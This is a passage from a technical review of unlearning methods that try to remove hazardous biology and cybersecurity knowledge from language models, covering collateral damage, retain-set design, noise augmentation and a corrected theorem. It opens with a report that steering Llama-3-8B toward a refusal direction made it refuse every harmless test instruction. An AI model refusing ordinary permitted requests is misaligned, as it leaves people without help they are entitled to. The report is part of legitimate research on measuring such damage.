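MMLU can miss the loss of an ordinary skill. In the clearest example, the researchers pushed Llama-3-8B's activations toward a direction associated with refusal. The model then refused every harmless instruction in their test, up from 3.8% before unlearning, but its MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 62.5. With a random direction, the refusal rate was 4.8%. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can misclassify a few replies but hardly all of them.

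Random directions had smaller effects elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 10.1% to 6.8%, even though this model had barely unlearned the hazardous material. In a welcome but equally unplanned change, Mistral-7B chose the stereotyped word in fill-in-the-blank sentences 46.8% of the time, down from 60.8%.

Developers can't predict which ordinary skill will suffer, so they need a varied set of everyday tasks with written answers. For each task, they should count wrong answers and unusable ones separately.

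### Which losses are intended

Film reviews have nothing to do with bioweapons, so any loss there is damage. In virology, researchers disagree about what a lower score means.

Dang and colleagues expect an unlearned model to keep its accuracy in college biology and computer security, and count a drop as a failure. Li and colleagues imply the same view of introductory virology when they criticise their own first method. Thaker and colleagues, by contrast, would expect effective unlearning to lower scores on any questions that overlap with the forgotten material.

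Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest contains basic facts to preserve, such as the role of mitochondria. The middle level contains expert virology and other precursor knowledge. WMDP tests this level, and unlearning should remove it. The highest contains instructions for weapons, which the researchers hope to put out of reach by removing the middle level. MMLU's virology questions aren't labelled by level, and a single subject could contain both the lowest and middle levels.

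The boundary also depends on value judgements. WMDP includes questions about viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. These made up 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in an early version of the benchmark. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but judge that wide public access to it would bring little value and could do harm. A patient who wants to understand a proposed gene therapy might reasonably disagree. Li and colleagues also concede that removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

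A simple calculation limits how much of the virology loss can be intended. Suppose that $k$ of the 166 questions depend on hazardous knowledge, that the unlearned model guesses on those and that it answers the rest as well as before. If the base model was equally good at both kinds, the expected number of lost answers is

$$
k\,(0.524 - 0.25).
$$

For this to equal the 44 answers that Zephyr-7B lost, $k$ must be about 160, so almost every virology question in MMLU would have to depend on hazardous knowledge. The assumption most favourable to RMU is that the base model knew the answer to every hazardous question. Even then, the model would lose only 0.75 answers per hazardous question on average, because it still guesses some correctly, and $k$ would have to be about 59, more than a third of the virology questions. The same reasoning for computer security gives 50 questions out of 100, or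 27 under the favourable assumption.

Overlap could therefore explain part of the loss, but it can explain all of it only if much of an ordinary university subject is too dangerous to keep.

Experts could settle the matter by labelling each question according to whether answering it requires knowledge that the developer wants to remove. Two experts from different organisations should label each question independently, before seeing any model's answers. Li and colleagues used a similar check, having two additional specialists review every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.

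The tester would then compare the base and unlearned models separately on questions to keep, questions to remove and questions on which the experts disagreed. If scores fell only on the questions to remove, that would support the view that the loss is intended. A similar fall on the questions to keep would be collateral damage. Scoring the disputed questions separately shows how much of the result depends on what a developer chooses to remove.

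MMLU alone has too few questions to measure this loss precisely. If the experts marked 46 of the virology questions for removal, the standard error of accuracy on that group would be about 7 percentage points. A tester would need to add questions from textbooks and professional exams, and could include some in everyday language to measure the effect on patients and office workers.

Another approach is to test skills with a clear line between what the model should forget and what it should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tries to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU lowered performance on both the skills to be forgotten and those to be kept. Losing the latter has no safety benefit, so it is collateral damage. However, the two sets of problems share digits and format, which may make them harder to separate than virology and general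 biology.

*Safe Unlearning* (2024) tests a method that trains a model away from harmful answers instead of scrambling its activations on a whole field. When asked 100 harmless questions related to harmful ones, the unlearned models still answered 97% and 99% of them helpfully, a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions. Refusing to give harmful answers is a narrower goal than losing the knowledge behind them, so the result does not show that this method would remove expert virology better than RMU. But the question set directly measures what an ordinary user cares about, and a tester could write a similar one for RMU, with questions about vaccines, food poisoning, password managers and firewalls.

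## Choosing the texts that protect harmless knowledge

RMU directly protects the model's performance only on the kinds of harmless text that appear in the retain set. How well the model still handles other harmless text depends on how closely that text resembles something in the set. A developer who wants the model to keep handling introductory virology, or letters that mention SARS-CoV-2, therefore needs to include similar texts.

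### What the WMDP retain sets contain

Li and colleagues built a retain set for each field. For biology, they collected PubMed papers from across the field. They left out papers in the forget set and used keywords to exclude others on hazardous topics, such as bioterrorism and viral vector research. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for six harmless topics: data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming.

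Keyword exclusion keeps hazardous papers out of a set that the model is meant to remember, but it also removes harmless ones. For example, it would probably remove a paper on how hospitals prepare for bioterrorism. The excluded keywords are topics rather than pathogen names, so some papers that mention SARS-CoV-2 may still be in the set.

The cybersecurity searches have a similar effect. One of the search phrases for the forget set was "firewall bypass", and none of the six harmless topics would reliably turn up a guide to setting up a firewall. The word "firewall" is therefore probably much more common in the forget set than in the harmless texts, so unlearning may make the model worse at helping an office manager set one up.

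### Why researchers train on Wikipedia instead

Li and colleagues released both sets but trained on neither. They used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because they found that their method worked better when the retain set was "qualitatively distinct" from the forget set. Training on similar texts could teach the model what it was supposed to lose. They reported this for the first version of their method, which did not yet use RMU's random direction, and gave no figures.

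They also acknowledged that with WikiText as the retain set, the method "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain", and they encouraged other researchers to try the subject-specific sets.

Many later studies kept WikiText anyway. Both *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) and *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) chose it on the presumption that its content was unrelated to the forget set. Being unrelated is also its weakness, because such articles seldom contain forget terms.

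The amount of text is also small. For RMU, *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient* sampled 800 passages of 512 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. A term that occurs once in every million tokens of Wikipedia would be missing from about two-thirds of samples that size. RMU would then never train the model to keep its activations unchanged on harmless text containing that term.

### Adding harmless uses of the term to the two-weight example

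In the two-weight example, the training data fixed only the sum of $w_p$, the weight on the forget term, and $w_h$, the weight on the hazardous context. Now suppose that a share $q$ of the retain texts contain the term in a harmless context, so that $p = 1$ and $h = 0$. The loss becomes

$$
(w_p + w_h - s)^2 + \alpha\,q\,w_p^2 .
$$

The second part is zero only if $w_p = 0$, and the first part then requires $w_h = s$. The whole shift now depends on the context, so a harmless prompt that contains the term is not shifted. This holds for any $q$ above zero, but if $q$ is very small, the correction is weak and a short training run may end before the correction is complete.

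We can use the same reasoning to compare retain sets if we split the context into two cues, the field (such as virology) and the hazard itself. A forget text then has three cues: the term, the field and the hazard. With only general text in the retain set, the smallest-weight solution gives each cue a weight of $s/3$. The table shows the shift on three kinds of harmless prompt after adding other texts to the general text.

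| Retain set | Unrelated question with the term | Neighbouring question without the term | Neighbouring question with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | $s/3$ | $s/3$ | $2s/3$ |
| Plus text from the field without the term | $s/2$ | $0$ | $s/2$ |
| Plus unrelated text with the term | $0$ | $s/2$ | $s/2$ |
| Plus harmless text from the field with the term | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The second row shows a risk of keyword exclusion. Harmless biology papers stop the model from using the field as a cue, so the term and the hazard together have to produce the whole shift, and the reaction to a stray term rises from $s/3$ to $s/2$. A biology set without forget terms could therefore improve the model's answer to the nursing student's general question about flu but worsen its answer to the person who pastes in a letter mentioning SARS-CoV-2.

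Protecting only some terms can backfire in the same way. If the forget texts contain two terms and the retain set covers only one, the other must produce more of the shift. In a real model, related words share much of their internal representation, so protecting one would probably protect the other to some extent. These predictions come from a toy model with equally strong cues and still need testing on a real model.

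### General text

General text should protect everyday language and knowledge far from the forget set. It interferes little with forgetting because it has little in common with the hazardous papers. Ling and colleagues' results with Zephyr-7B fit this description. They trained their RMU models with WikiText, and the models kept nearly all of their accuracy on MMLU but fell almost to chance when a WMDP question came before the MMLU question.

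Even general text has to be varied. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) replaced the usual retain data with questions from a single subject, either language science or social science. With most of the baseline methods, accuracy fell by around 0.15 on the questions the model was meant to keep answering correctly.

### Text from the same field

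No published experiment seems to change only the retain set under RMU. The best evidence on using retain text from the same field as the material being removed therefore comes from other unlearning methods, which mostly remove facts about people rather than hazardous science.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) made the most direct comparison. It used gradient ascent to remove knowledge about chosen entities, with either Wikipedia text or text about neighbouring subjects as the retain set. Compared with Wikipedia text, the neighbouring text slightly raised the score on questions about those subjects, from 0.564 to 0.584 with one type of retain term and from 0.603 to 0.616 with another. The forgetting score barely changed, by less than 0.006 in both cases.

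This is some evidence against Li and colleagues' fear of relearning, though a person's biography is easier to separate from related knowledge than dangerous virology is. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) is closer in method. It describes an unlearning competition entry that used Adaptive RMU with a retain set matched to the task instead of WikiText, and found that the method still worked. It did not include a WikiText run for comparison, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

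A developer who can use only a few retain texts should probably favour those nearest the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured each retain example's distance from the forget set in the model's internal representation. Unlearning did more damage to the closer examples, so the paper's method samples them more often during training. *GRACE* (2026) instead chooses retain texts using gradients, which show how training on a text would change the model's weights.

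Closeness can also be a matter of form. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, removed facts about ten famous people, including J. K. Rowling, from a Llama-3-8B model. They used four output-based methods and tested three kinds of neighbouring question:

- questions about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain's work on a river
- questions about close associates, such as Emma Watson's first lead role
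- questions with the same sentence structure as the forget questions, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

Performance fell most on the questions with the same structure. Using them as the retain set preserved performance on such questions better than the other two retain sets did, by an average of 14.7 or 7.35 percentage points depending on the retain term. On the remaining questions, it did about as well as the others. Rewording the questions did not remove the effect, so sentence structure may not be the whole explanation.

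Chang and Lee did not test hazardous knowledge. If their result carries over, it supports using harmless research papers as the protective texts, because they would discourage the model from treating scientific style as a sign of hazard.

Newer work has begun to mix the two sources. For WMDP, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines harmless academic texts with general text such as WikiText. The academic texts are meant to preserve behaviour near the forget set, and the general text everything else.

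### Harmless texts that contain the forget terms

The retain set needs texts that use forget terms harmlessly, such as travel advice that mentions SARS-CoV-2 or a history lesson that mentions anthrax, because neither general text nor keyword-filtered biology teaches the model that these terms can be harmless. Such texts should protect the model's responses to the letter writer and the geography question. They should also weaken forgetting more than general text does, because lists of keywords alone can produce most of RMU's effect on WMDP-Bio. If the model can no longer rely on those words, it has to learn another cue in the same short training run.

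Li and colleagues already collected suitable candidate texts for cybersecurity. They had a language model rate passages from GitHub and told it to give low ratings to textbooks and lists of resources that discuss hacking without enough detail to carry it out. They discarded these passages, although many probably contain forget terms. Experts could check the lowest-rated passages and add the harmless ones to the retain set.

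The closest test of this option is again about people. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, made a Llama-3.1-8B model forget 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, including Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence. They compared a retain set of facts about things linked to each person, such as Florence, with one about other people in the same profession. The first set resembles harmless text that contains forget terms, because "Florence" also appears in the forget set. The second resembles text from the same field.

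With two of the three unlearning methods, the linked facts led to more forgetting, not less as one would expect. But general ability was consistently better with the people from the same profession, and the difference was large for GradDiff. Its overall utility score, 0.73 before unlearning, reached 0.65 with people from the same profession. With the linked facts, the score was below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people.

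The amount of text may explain much of this. The set of linked facts had 364 examples and the set based on profession had 1,144, with 293 general examples added to each. Bushipaka and colleagues also tried equal numbers of both kinds. This mixture was smaller than the set based on profession, but it preserved the most ability under the two preference-based methods, NPO and DPO. It preserved less under GradDiff. They recommend including several kinds of neighbouring text, but their results support this only for some methods.

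### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a forget text and a harmless text with the same field, terms, style and length. For example, a forget paper on altering a virus could go with a paper on vaccinating people against the same virus. The two texts differ only in the hazard, so the model can't satisfy both parts of the loss by reacting to vocabulary or style. The last row of the table above shows this case, where no harmless prompt gets any shift.

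The RMU loss also shows how pairs could weaken forgetting. Suppose both texts in a pair begin with the same sentence. Because the model reads from left to right, it must compute the same activation $\mathbf{a}$ for the opening of both. The forget term pulls it toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$ and the retain term toward the base model's activation $\mathbf{a}_0$. If the two texts are equally long and appear equally often, the best compromise is

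$$
\mathbf{a} = \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} + \alpha\,\mathbf{a}_0}{1 + \alpha}.
$$

With $\alpha = 1200$, the activation moves less than 0.1% of the way toward the target. A larger shift can start only where the two texts diverge. Ordinary users need this delay, but a WMDP question is often only a sentence or two long and may end before a clear sign of hazard appears, so the WMDP score could stay high.

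Pairs would also be expensive, because experts would have to check that each harmless text contains none of the knowledge the model should lose. The retain term would protect any such knowledge left in the texts. Developers would not need to write anything hazardous, since they already have the forget texts.

Researchers have used matched texts more for testing than for training. Ling and colleagues, for instance, use harmless and hazard-related cues to measure how a finished model reacts. Bushipaka and colleagues paired texts during training, but by person rather than by hazard. They showed the model each forget example only alongside retain examples linked to the same person, plus some general ones. Under DPO, this improved forgetting by 12% over rotating through unrelated pairs and kept general ability at the same level.

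### Limits on what a retain set can do

Good retain texts can be hard to find. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) concluded that existing methods need plenty of text from the areas most likely to be damaged, and that developers often can't collect it. *SHRED* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that uses no retain set. The shortage is less serious for WMDP because Li and colleagues published two retain sets that anyone can use.

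The damage also depends partly on the base model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, applied RMU and two other methods to six models that differed in how much internal structure the forget and retain subjects shared. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about four times less on retain text under two of the methods, and 1.3 times less under the third. The data and methods were the same for all six models, so the overlap must have caused the difference. If virology and general biology share much of their structure in a model, a better retain set may reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

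### How the forget set changes the task

A forget set that contains ordinary science makes more work for the retain set. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tested this by changing the forget set and always using WikiText as the retain set. They compared four forget sets for biology:

- **Expert:** the papers that Li and colleagues collected.
- **Textbook:** synthetic textbook chapters by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It divided biosecurity into 10 subfields, wrote 800 bullet points for readers from elementary school to PhD level, and expanded them into 4,000 chapters. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.
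- **Filtered:** passages that GPT-4o-mini judged relevant in two large collections of general text.
- **Keyword:** facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given only a keyword for the field.

The table shows accuracy after Representation Rerouting, another method that changes activations. Each score is the average across the three training settings that best balanced forgetting and general ability.

| Model and forget set | WMDP-Bio | College biology | College medicine | MMLU |
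|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| Expert | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| Textbook | 31.8 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| Filtered | 37.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 28.6 |
| Keyword | 37.5 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| Expert | 29.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 53.7 |
| Textbook | 37.7 | 73.4 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| Filtered | 26.8 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 42.7 |
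| Keyword | 67.2 | 74.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 |

The filtered set did the most harm on both models and reduced college biology scores to about chance, probably because its passages contained a lot of ordinary biology, which WikiText did too little to protect. The keyword set spared the neighbouring subjects, but on Llama-3-8B it removed almost no hazardous knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the textbooks are comparable to the expert set, but which set does less damage to neighbouring science depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, the textbooks lowered the college biology score by 16 points and the expert papers by only 3. On Llama-3-8B, the textbooks lowered it by 1 point and the expert papers by 17, but the textbooks also left more hazardous knowledge in place. Chapters for schoolchildren are a questionable choice for a forget set, since they probably contain basic facts that the model should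 keep.

The paper's RMU results for these biology subjects are less reliable because the two models' MMLU columns appear to be swapped. Mistral-7B's reported score with the keyword set is 62.8, above its base score of 59.6, and the paper's averages can generally be reproduced only with the other model's base score. With the columns switched back, RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's college biology score to 60.4 with the expert set and 66.0 with the textbooks. The college medicine scores were 44.3 and 53.6, respectively. The textbooks again removed less of the hazardous knowledge, leaving WMDP-Bio at 49.2, compared with 27.8 for the expert set.

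For cybersecurity, Zhu and colleagues also tested CTFTime, a forget set that other researchers had scraped from the web and filtered by length or keywords. Their results show that such crude filtering can destroy a skill unrelated to hacking. After RMU with CTFTime, Mistral-7B's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 50.2 to 4.5, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 75.3 to 1.8. With the expert set, Mistral-7B scored 48.2 and Llama-3-8B scored 51.8. The damage from CTFTime barely showed on MMLU, where Mistral-7B kept its base score and Llama-3-8B lost 5 points.

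A forget set can also be too broad because it includes facts the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that under gradient ascent, such facts caused most of the damage to retained abilities and contributed little to forgetting. RMU may behave differently, but the finding is a reason to be careful with textbooks written by another model, which may contain such facts. Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B could also write effective textbooks, so a developer could have the model being unlearned write its own.

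### Labelling what is in scope

Another approach is to make the boundary explicit in the training examples. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the scope of a forget text as every text that expresses the same knowledge, however it is worded. The model should keep its original answers to anything outside that scope. In a case study on WMDP-Bio, they found that GradDiff erased knowledge both inside and outside the scope.

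Liao and colleagues use advanced reasoning models to write a target for each forget example. Each target contains reasoning about the knowledge to be removed, followed by a suitable response. They train the model undergoing unlearning to produce these targets, while a gradient-ascent term suppresses the original content. They report that the method beat the alternatives on WMDP at both forgetting and retention.

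The method trains the model's output text, so its success doesn't show that the same examples would help RMU. The model could also learn to produce a written explanation whenever a forget term appears, regardless of the prompt's meaning. Ruling that out would still require harmless examples with the same terms.

### Keeping test questions out of the training data

If a model scores low on perturbed MMLU, adding some of those questions to the retain set would probably raise the score, but the model might only learn to ignore "SARS-CoV-2" when it appears as an answer option. It could still respond with gibberish to a pasted letter that contains the term.

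ECO's classifier learned a similar shortcut, relying on the word "college" in the opening line of each prompt. Thaker and colleagues found that its developers had trained it on the evaluation questions instead of the WMDP forget set. A retain set made of MMLU questions with their usual opening line could teach an RMU model the same shortcut.

Even a proper split of the questions may not be enough. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was 49.4% on virology and 66.0% on computer security, compared with 25.9% and 45.0% for RMU. They report these results with caution because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and a real user's questions would look different.

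A developer should therefore put all texts from the same article in either the training data or the test data, and search the retain set for near-copies of MMLU questions. The developer should also divide the forget terms into two lists, using one to choose harmless retain texts and saving the other for insertion tests. If the model improves only on the terms used in training, it has learned a list of exceptions. Improvement on the unseen terms as well would be much better evidence that it has stopped treating vocabulary as a sign of hazard.

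## Changing the training to weaken the reaction

A developer who lacks suitable retain texts can change the training procedure instead. Dang and colleagues designed Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) for this purpose. It keeps the same forget and retain sets and changes only the target for the retain texts.

### How RNA works

With RNA, a training step of RMU goes as follows:

1. The frozen base model reads a retain text and computes its activations at one layer, usually layer 7.
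2. The software draws a random vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \nu\mathbf{I})$ and adds it to those activations.
3. The retain part of the loss pulls the model in training toward the noisy activations instead of the exact ones.
4. The forget part pushes activations on hazardous text toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$, as usual.

The retain part of the loss becomes

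$$
\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - \big(M_{\text{frozen}}(t) + \boldsymbol{\delta}\big)\right\|_2^2\right].
$$

RMU already runs the base model on every retain text, so RNA adds almost no computing time. For output-based methods, the noisy activation passes through the rest of the base model, and the resulting output becomes the target. Dang and colleagues expect the noise to make prompts with a forget term harder to distinguish from prompts without one.

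The size of the noise is unclear. The best setting for RMU on Zephyr-7B was $\nu = 0.03$. If $\nu$ is the variance, as the formula indicates, a noise vector with 4,096 coordinates has a typical length of $\sqrt{4096 \times 0.03} \approx 11$, longer than RMU's target, which has length 6.5. If the code treats $\nu$ as the standard deviation, the length is about 1.9, which fits better with the paper's description of the noise as small.

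The noise also averages out. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the trained model's activation, $\mathbf{a}_0$ is the base model's and $d$ is the number of coordinates, then

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\left\|\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}_0 - \boldsymbol{\delta}\right\|^2 = \left\|\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}_0\right\|^2 + d\,\nu .
$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so on average RNA leaves RMU's training goal unchanged. Any benefit must come from the randomness of the individual steps. This randomness may weaken the unlearning. Dang and colleagues use Adam, a training algorithm that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so noisier gradients would shrink the steady push toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$.

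### Theorem 2 and what it can guarantee

Dang and colleagues support RNA with a second theorem. It compares how much a forget term changes the loss on a harmless prompt in two models, one trained with RNA and one without. They say that the RNA model "rejects" the effect of the term if its loss changes in the opposite direction or not at all. The theorem gives the probability of this as approximately

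$$
P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right].
$$

As in Theorem 1, $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance that the forget term causes. The ratio $r$ compares how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the activation with and without the term: $r = \|\mathbf{g}^{\text{per}}\| / \|\mathbf{g}\|$, where $\mathbf{g}^{\text{per}}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are the gradients in the two cases. If $\eta = \nu$ and the gradients are equally long, then $r = 1$ and

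$$
P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(0.5)}{\pi} \approx 0.35 .
$$

$P$ is always below one half, because the arctangent of a positive number is positive. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this bound, but they also write that rejection happens "with high probability".

The formula also contains a slip. In the proof, the forget term changes the ordinary model's loss by about $\mathbf{g}^\top\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the disturbance. In the RNA model, two independent noise vectors add to this change:

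$$
\mathbf{g}^\top\boldsymbol{\epsilon} + (\mathbf{g}^{\text{per}})^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}_1 - \mathbf{g}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}_2 .
$$

The two noise terms together have variance $\nu(\|\mathbf{g}^{\text{per}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{g}\|^2)$, and $\mathbf{g}^\top\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ has variance $\eta\|\mathbf{g}\|^2$. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, whose scale is the ratio of their standard deviations:

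$$
\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\eta}}\,\sqrt{1+r^2} .
$$

The paper has $1 + r$ in place of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. With the correction, the worked example gives

$$
P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.30 .
$$

More noise raises the probability, to 0.39 if $\nu$ is four times $\eta$ and to 0.48 if it is a hundred times $\eta$. But a value near one half only means that the noise is much larger than the effect of the term, so the change is about equally likely to go in either direction. More noise also makes the changes larger. In the worked example, the change in loss has three times as much variance for the RNA model as for the ordinary model, so under the theorem's own assumptions, a forget term disturbs the RNA model more.

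The definition of rejection is another weakness. Because $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ averages to zero, the forget term lowers the ordinary model's loss about half the time. In those cases, "rejecting" the effect means turning a decrease in loss into an increase.

Theorem 2 also assumes noise in the activations of the finished model. RNA adds noise only to the training targets, so the finished model runs without it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about a model trained with RNA, and the only evidence for the method is experimental.

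### Results with one inserted term

The experiments are more encouraging. This table gives scores without and with RNA:

| Model and method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 43.3 → 56.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, RSV | 28.4 → 29.6 | 56.6 → 57.1 | 48.8 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 31.4 → 34.6 | 60.3 → 60.2 | 34.4 → 47.3 |
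| Mistral-7B, RMU | 31.7 → 31.7 | 58.2 → 58.6 | 27.2 → 42.2 |

RNA raised the score on prompts with the inserted term in every case and barely changed the ordinary MMLU score. On Zephyr-7B, the extra loss (the part of the gap with the base model that appears only when the term is present) fell from 10.9 to 6.0 points for RMU and from 14.8 to 1.2 for Adaptive RMU. Much of the reaction remained on the other two models, where inserting the term still lowered the score with RNA by 13 points for Llama-3-8B and 16 for Mistral-7B.

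The gain for RMU on Zephyr-7B is less certain than the others. Ling and colleagues scored 52.6 with plain RMU on a slightly easier version of the test, so RNA's five-point gain is no larger than the difference between two teams' scores with the same method.

RNA also restored some performance in neighbouring sciences. Llama-3-8B's college biology score rose from 34.7 to 60.4, a gain of about 4.5 standard errors, and Mistral-7B's rose from 25.0 to 38.1. In computer security, Mistral-7B gained 13 points and Llama-3-8B gained 4, which could easily be chance on a 100-question test.

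Adding RNA had little effect on ordinary skills. With RMU on Zephyr-7B, it changed the score on each of the eight common benchmarks by at most 0.8 points. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems with written reasoning fell from 15.1 to 13.1 without worked examples and from 40.8 to 40.6 with eight. When automated tools misspelled words in multiple-choice questions or replaced them with synonyms, RNA changed accuracy by less than one point.

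### Weight decay and dropout

Since RNA works by adding randomness to training, a more familiar technique might do the same job. Dang and colleagues tried two. Weight decay shrinks the model's weights slightly at each step, and dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero. These are the MMLU scores with the term inserted for six of their nine methods on Zephyr-7B:

| Method | No addition | Weight decay | Dropout | RNA |
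|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| DPO+MSE | 24.9 | 30.1 | 27.8 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO+KL | 33.3 | 45.4 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| NPO+MSE | 43.2 | 38.7 | 58.7 | 46.3 |

RNA had the highest score for seven of the nine methods. Weight decay scored higher than RNA with SimNPO+KL. Dropout scored highest with NPO+MSE, but only because it prevented the unlearning. That model's WMDP score was 51.9, close to the base model's 54.4.

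The comparison gives RNA an advantage, because Dang and colleagues tried ten noise levels for each activation-based method and reported the best, but used one strength of weight decay and one of dropout. With RMU, weight decay and dropout each produced nearly half of RNA's gain without any tuning. The results for Adaptive RMU and DPO+MSE are much stronger evidence for RNA, because tuning is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

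### Does RNA just unlearn less?

The WMDP score rose along with the perturbed MMLU score on Llama-3-8B and, to a lesser extent, on Zephyr-7B. RNA may therefore protect harmless prompts partly by unlearning less. Lowering $c$ would be a simpler way to unlearn less, and it also weakens the reaction to forget terms.

The experiment with BBC news articles supports this explanation. In the table, higher scores mean better answers, so successful unlearning would produce a low score in the first column and high scores in the other two.

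| Llama-2-7B | Forgotten articles | Harmless questions | Harmless questions after forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, $c = 130$ | 56.2 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| RMU, $c = 150$ | 13.7 | 18.0 | 18.7 |
| RMU, $c = 150$, with RNA | 53.9 | 51.0 | 45.3 |

At $c = 150$, plain RMU destroyed both harmless and forgotten knowledge. RNA restored both, giving almost the same result as plain RMU at $c = 130$. At $c = 100$, where plain RMU had removed too little, RNA did not help, and the last score fell from 51.0 to between 49.3 and 50.8, depending on the noise level. Dang and colleagues conclude that RNA doesn't work when the unlearning is too strong or too weak.

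RNA models also relearned the forgotten material faster than ordinary unlearned models when trained on it again, and they generally recovered more of it after further training on Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues suggest that RNA makes the model easier to train by smoothing its loss. Weaker unlearning would also make relearning faster, because there would be less to undo. In either case, a developer who plans to train the model further has to expect some of the hazardous knowledge to return.

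Weaker unlearning can't easily explain all of these gains. Mistral-7B's score with the inserted term rose by 15 points while its WMDP score stayed at 31.7. With NPO+KL on Zephyr-7B, the score with the term rose by 18.6 points while the WMDP score rose by only 0.5.

RNA still needs to be compared with plain RMU at a smaller $c$, chosen so that the two models have the same WMDP score. If the RNA model still did better with the term inserted, the noise would provide a benefit that weaker unlearning can't.

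### Removing the trigger or dulling it

If RNA stopped the model from treating hazardous vocabulary as a trigger, it should also help when the inserted text is longer. With RMU it did not. Dang and colleagues repeated the test with typical phrases from the forget set:

| Inserted phrase | RMU | RMU with RNA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 52.7 | 52.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 words | 48.3 | 47.5 | −0.8 |
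| 8 words | 44.6 | 42.8 | −1.8 |
| 16 words | 41.8 | 41.4 | −0.4 |

RSV gained 3.4 points with two words but only 0.5 with sixteen. Adaptive RMU gained more than 5 points with two and four words. Its printed RNA scores for eight and sixteen words are the same as those for two and four, probably because of a copying error. Some output-based methods improved at every length, and DPO+MSE always gained about 20 points or more.

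RNA therefore seems to weaken RMU's reaction to one name but not to other hazardous vocabulary. The two-weight example suggests why. The retain texts contain neither the forget term nor a hazardous context, so noise in their targets only adds a constant to the loss. The noise doesn't push the model to shift weight from the word to the context, whereas harmless retain texts that contain the term would.

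The benefit may also depend on the test used to choose the noise level. The best $\nu$ for RMU was 0.03 on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B but 0.07 on Llama-3-8B, and Adaptive RMU needed 0.08 on Zephyr-7B. On perturbed MMLU, accuracy first rose with the noise and then fell, although the formula in Theorem 2 predicts that it would level off rather than fall. Dang and colleagues found each value by training a model at every candidate level and keeping the best, which they concede would take a lot of computation for very large models. A developer who chooses the level using "SARS-CoV-2" should also report results for terms that weren't used to choose it.

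### Intervening only when the whole prompt looks hazardous

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes only on suspicious prompts. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as words about encryption.

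Their method selects about 20 features that are much more active on the forget set than on WikiText. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens, it then computes the share of tokens that activate at least one of them:

$$
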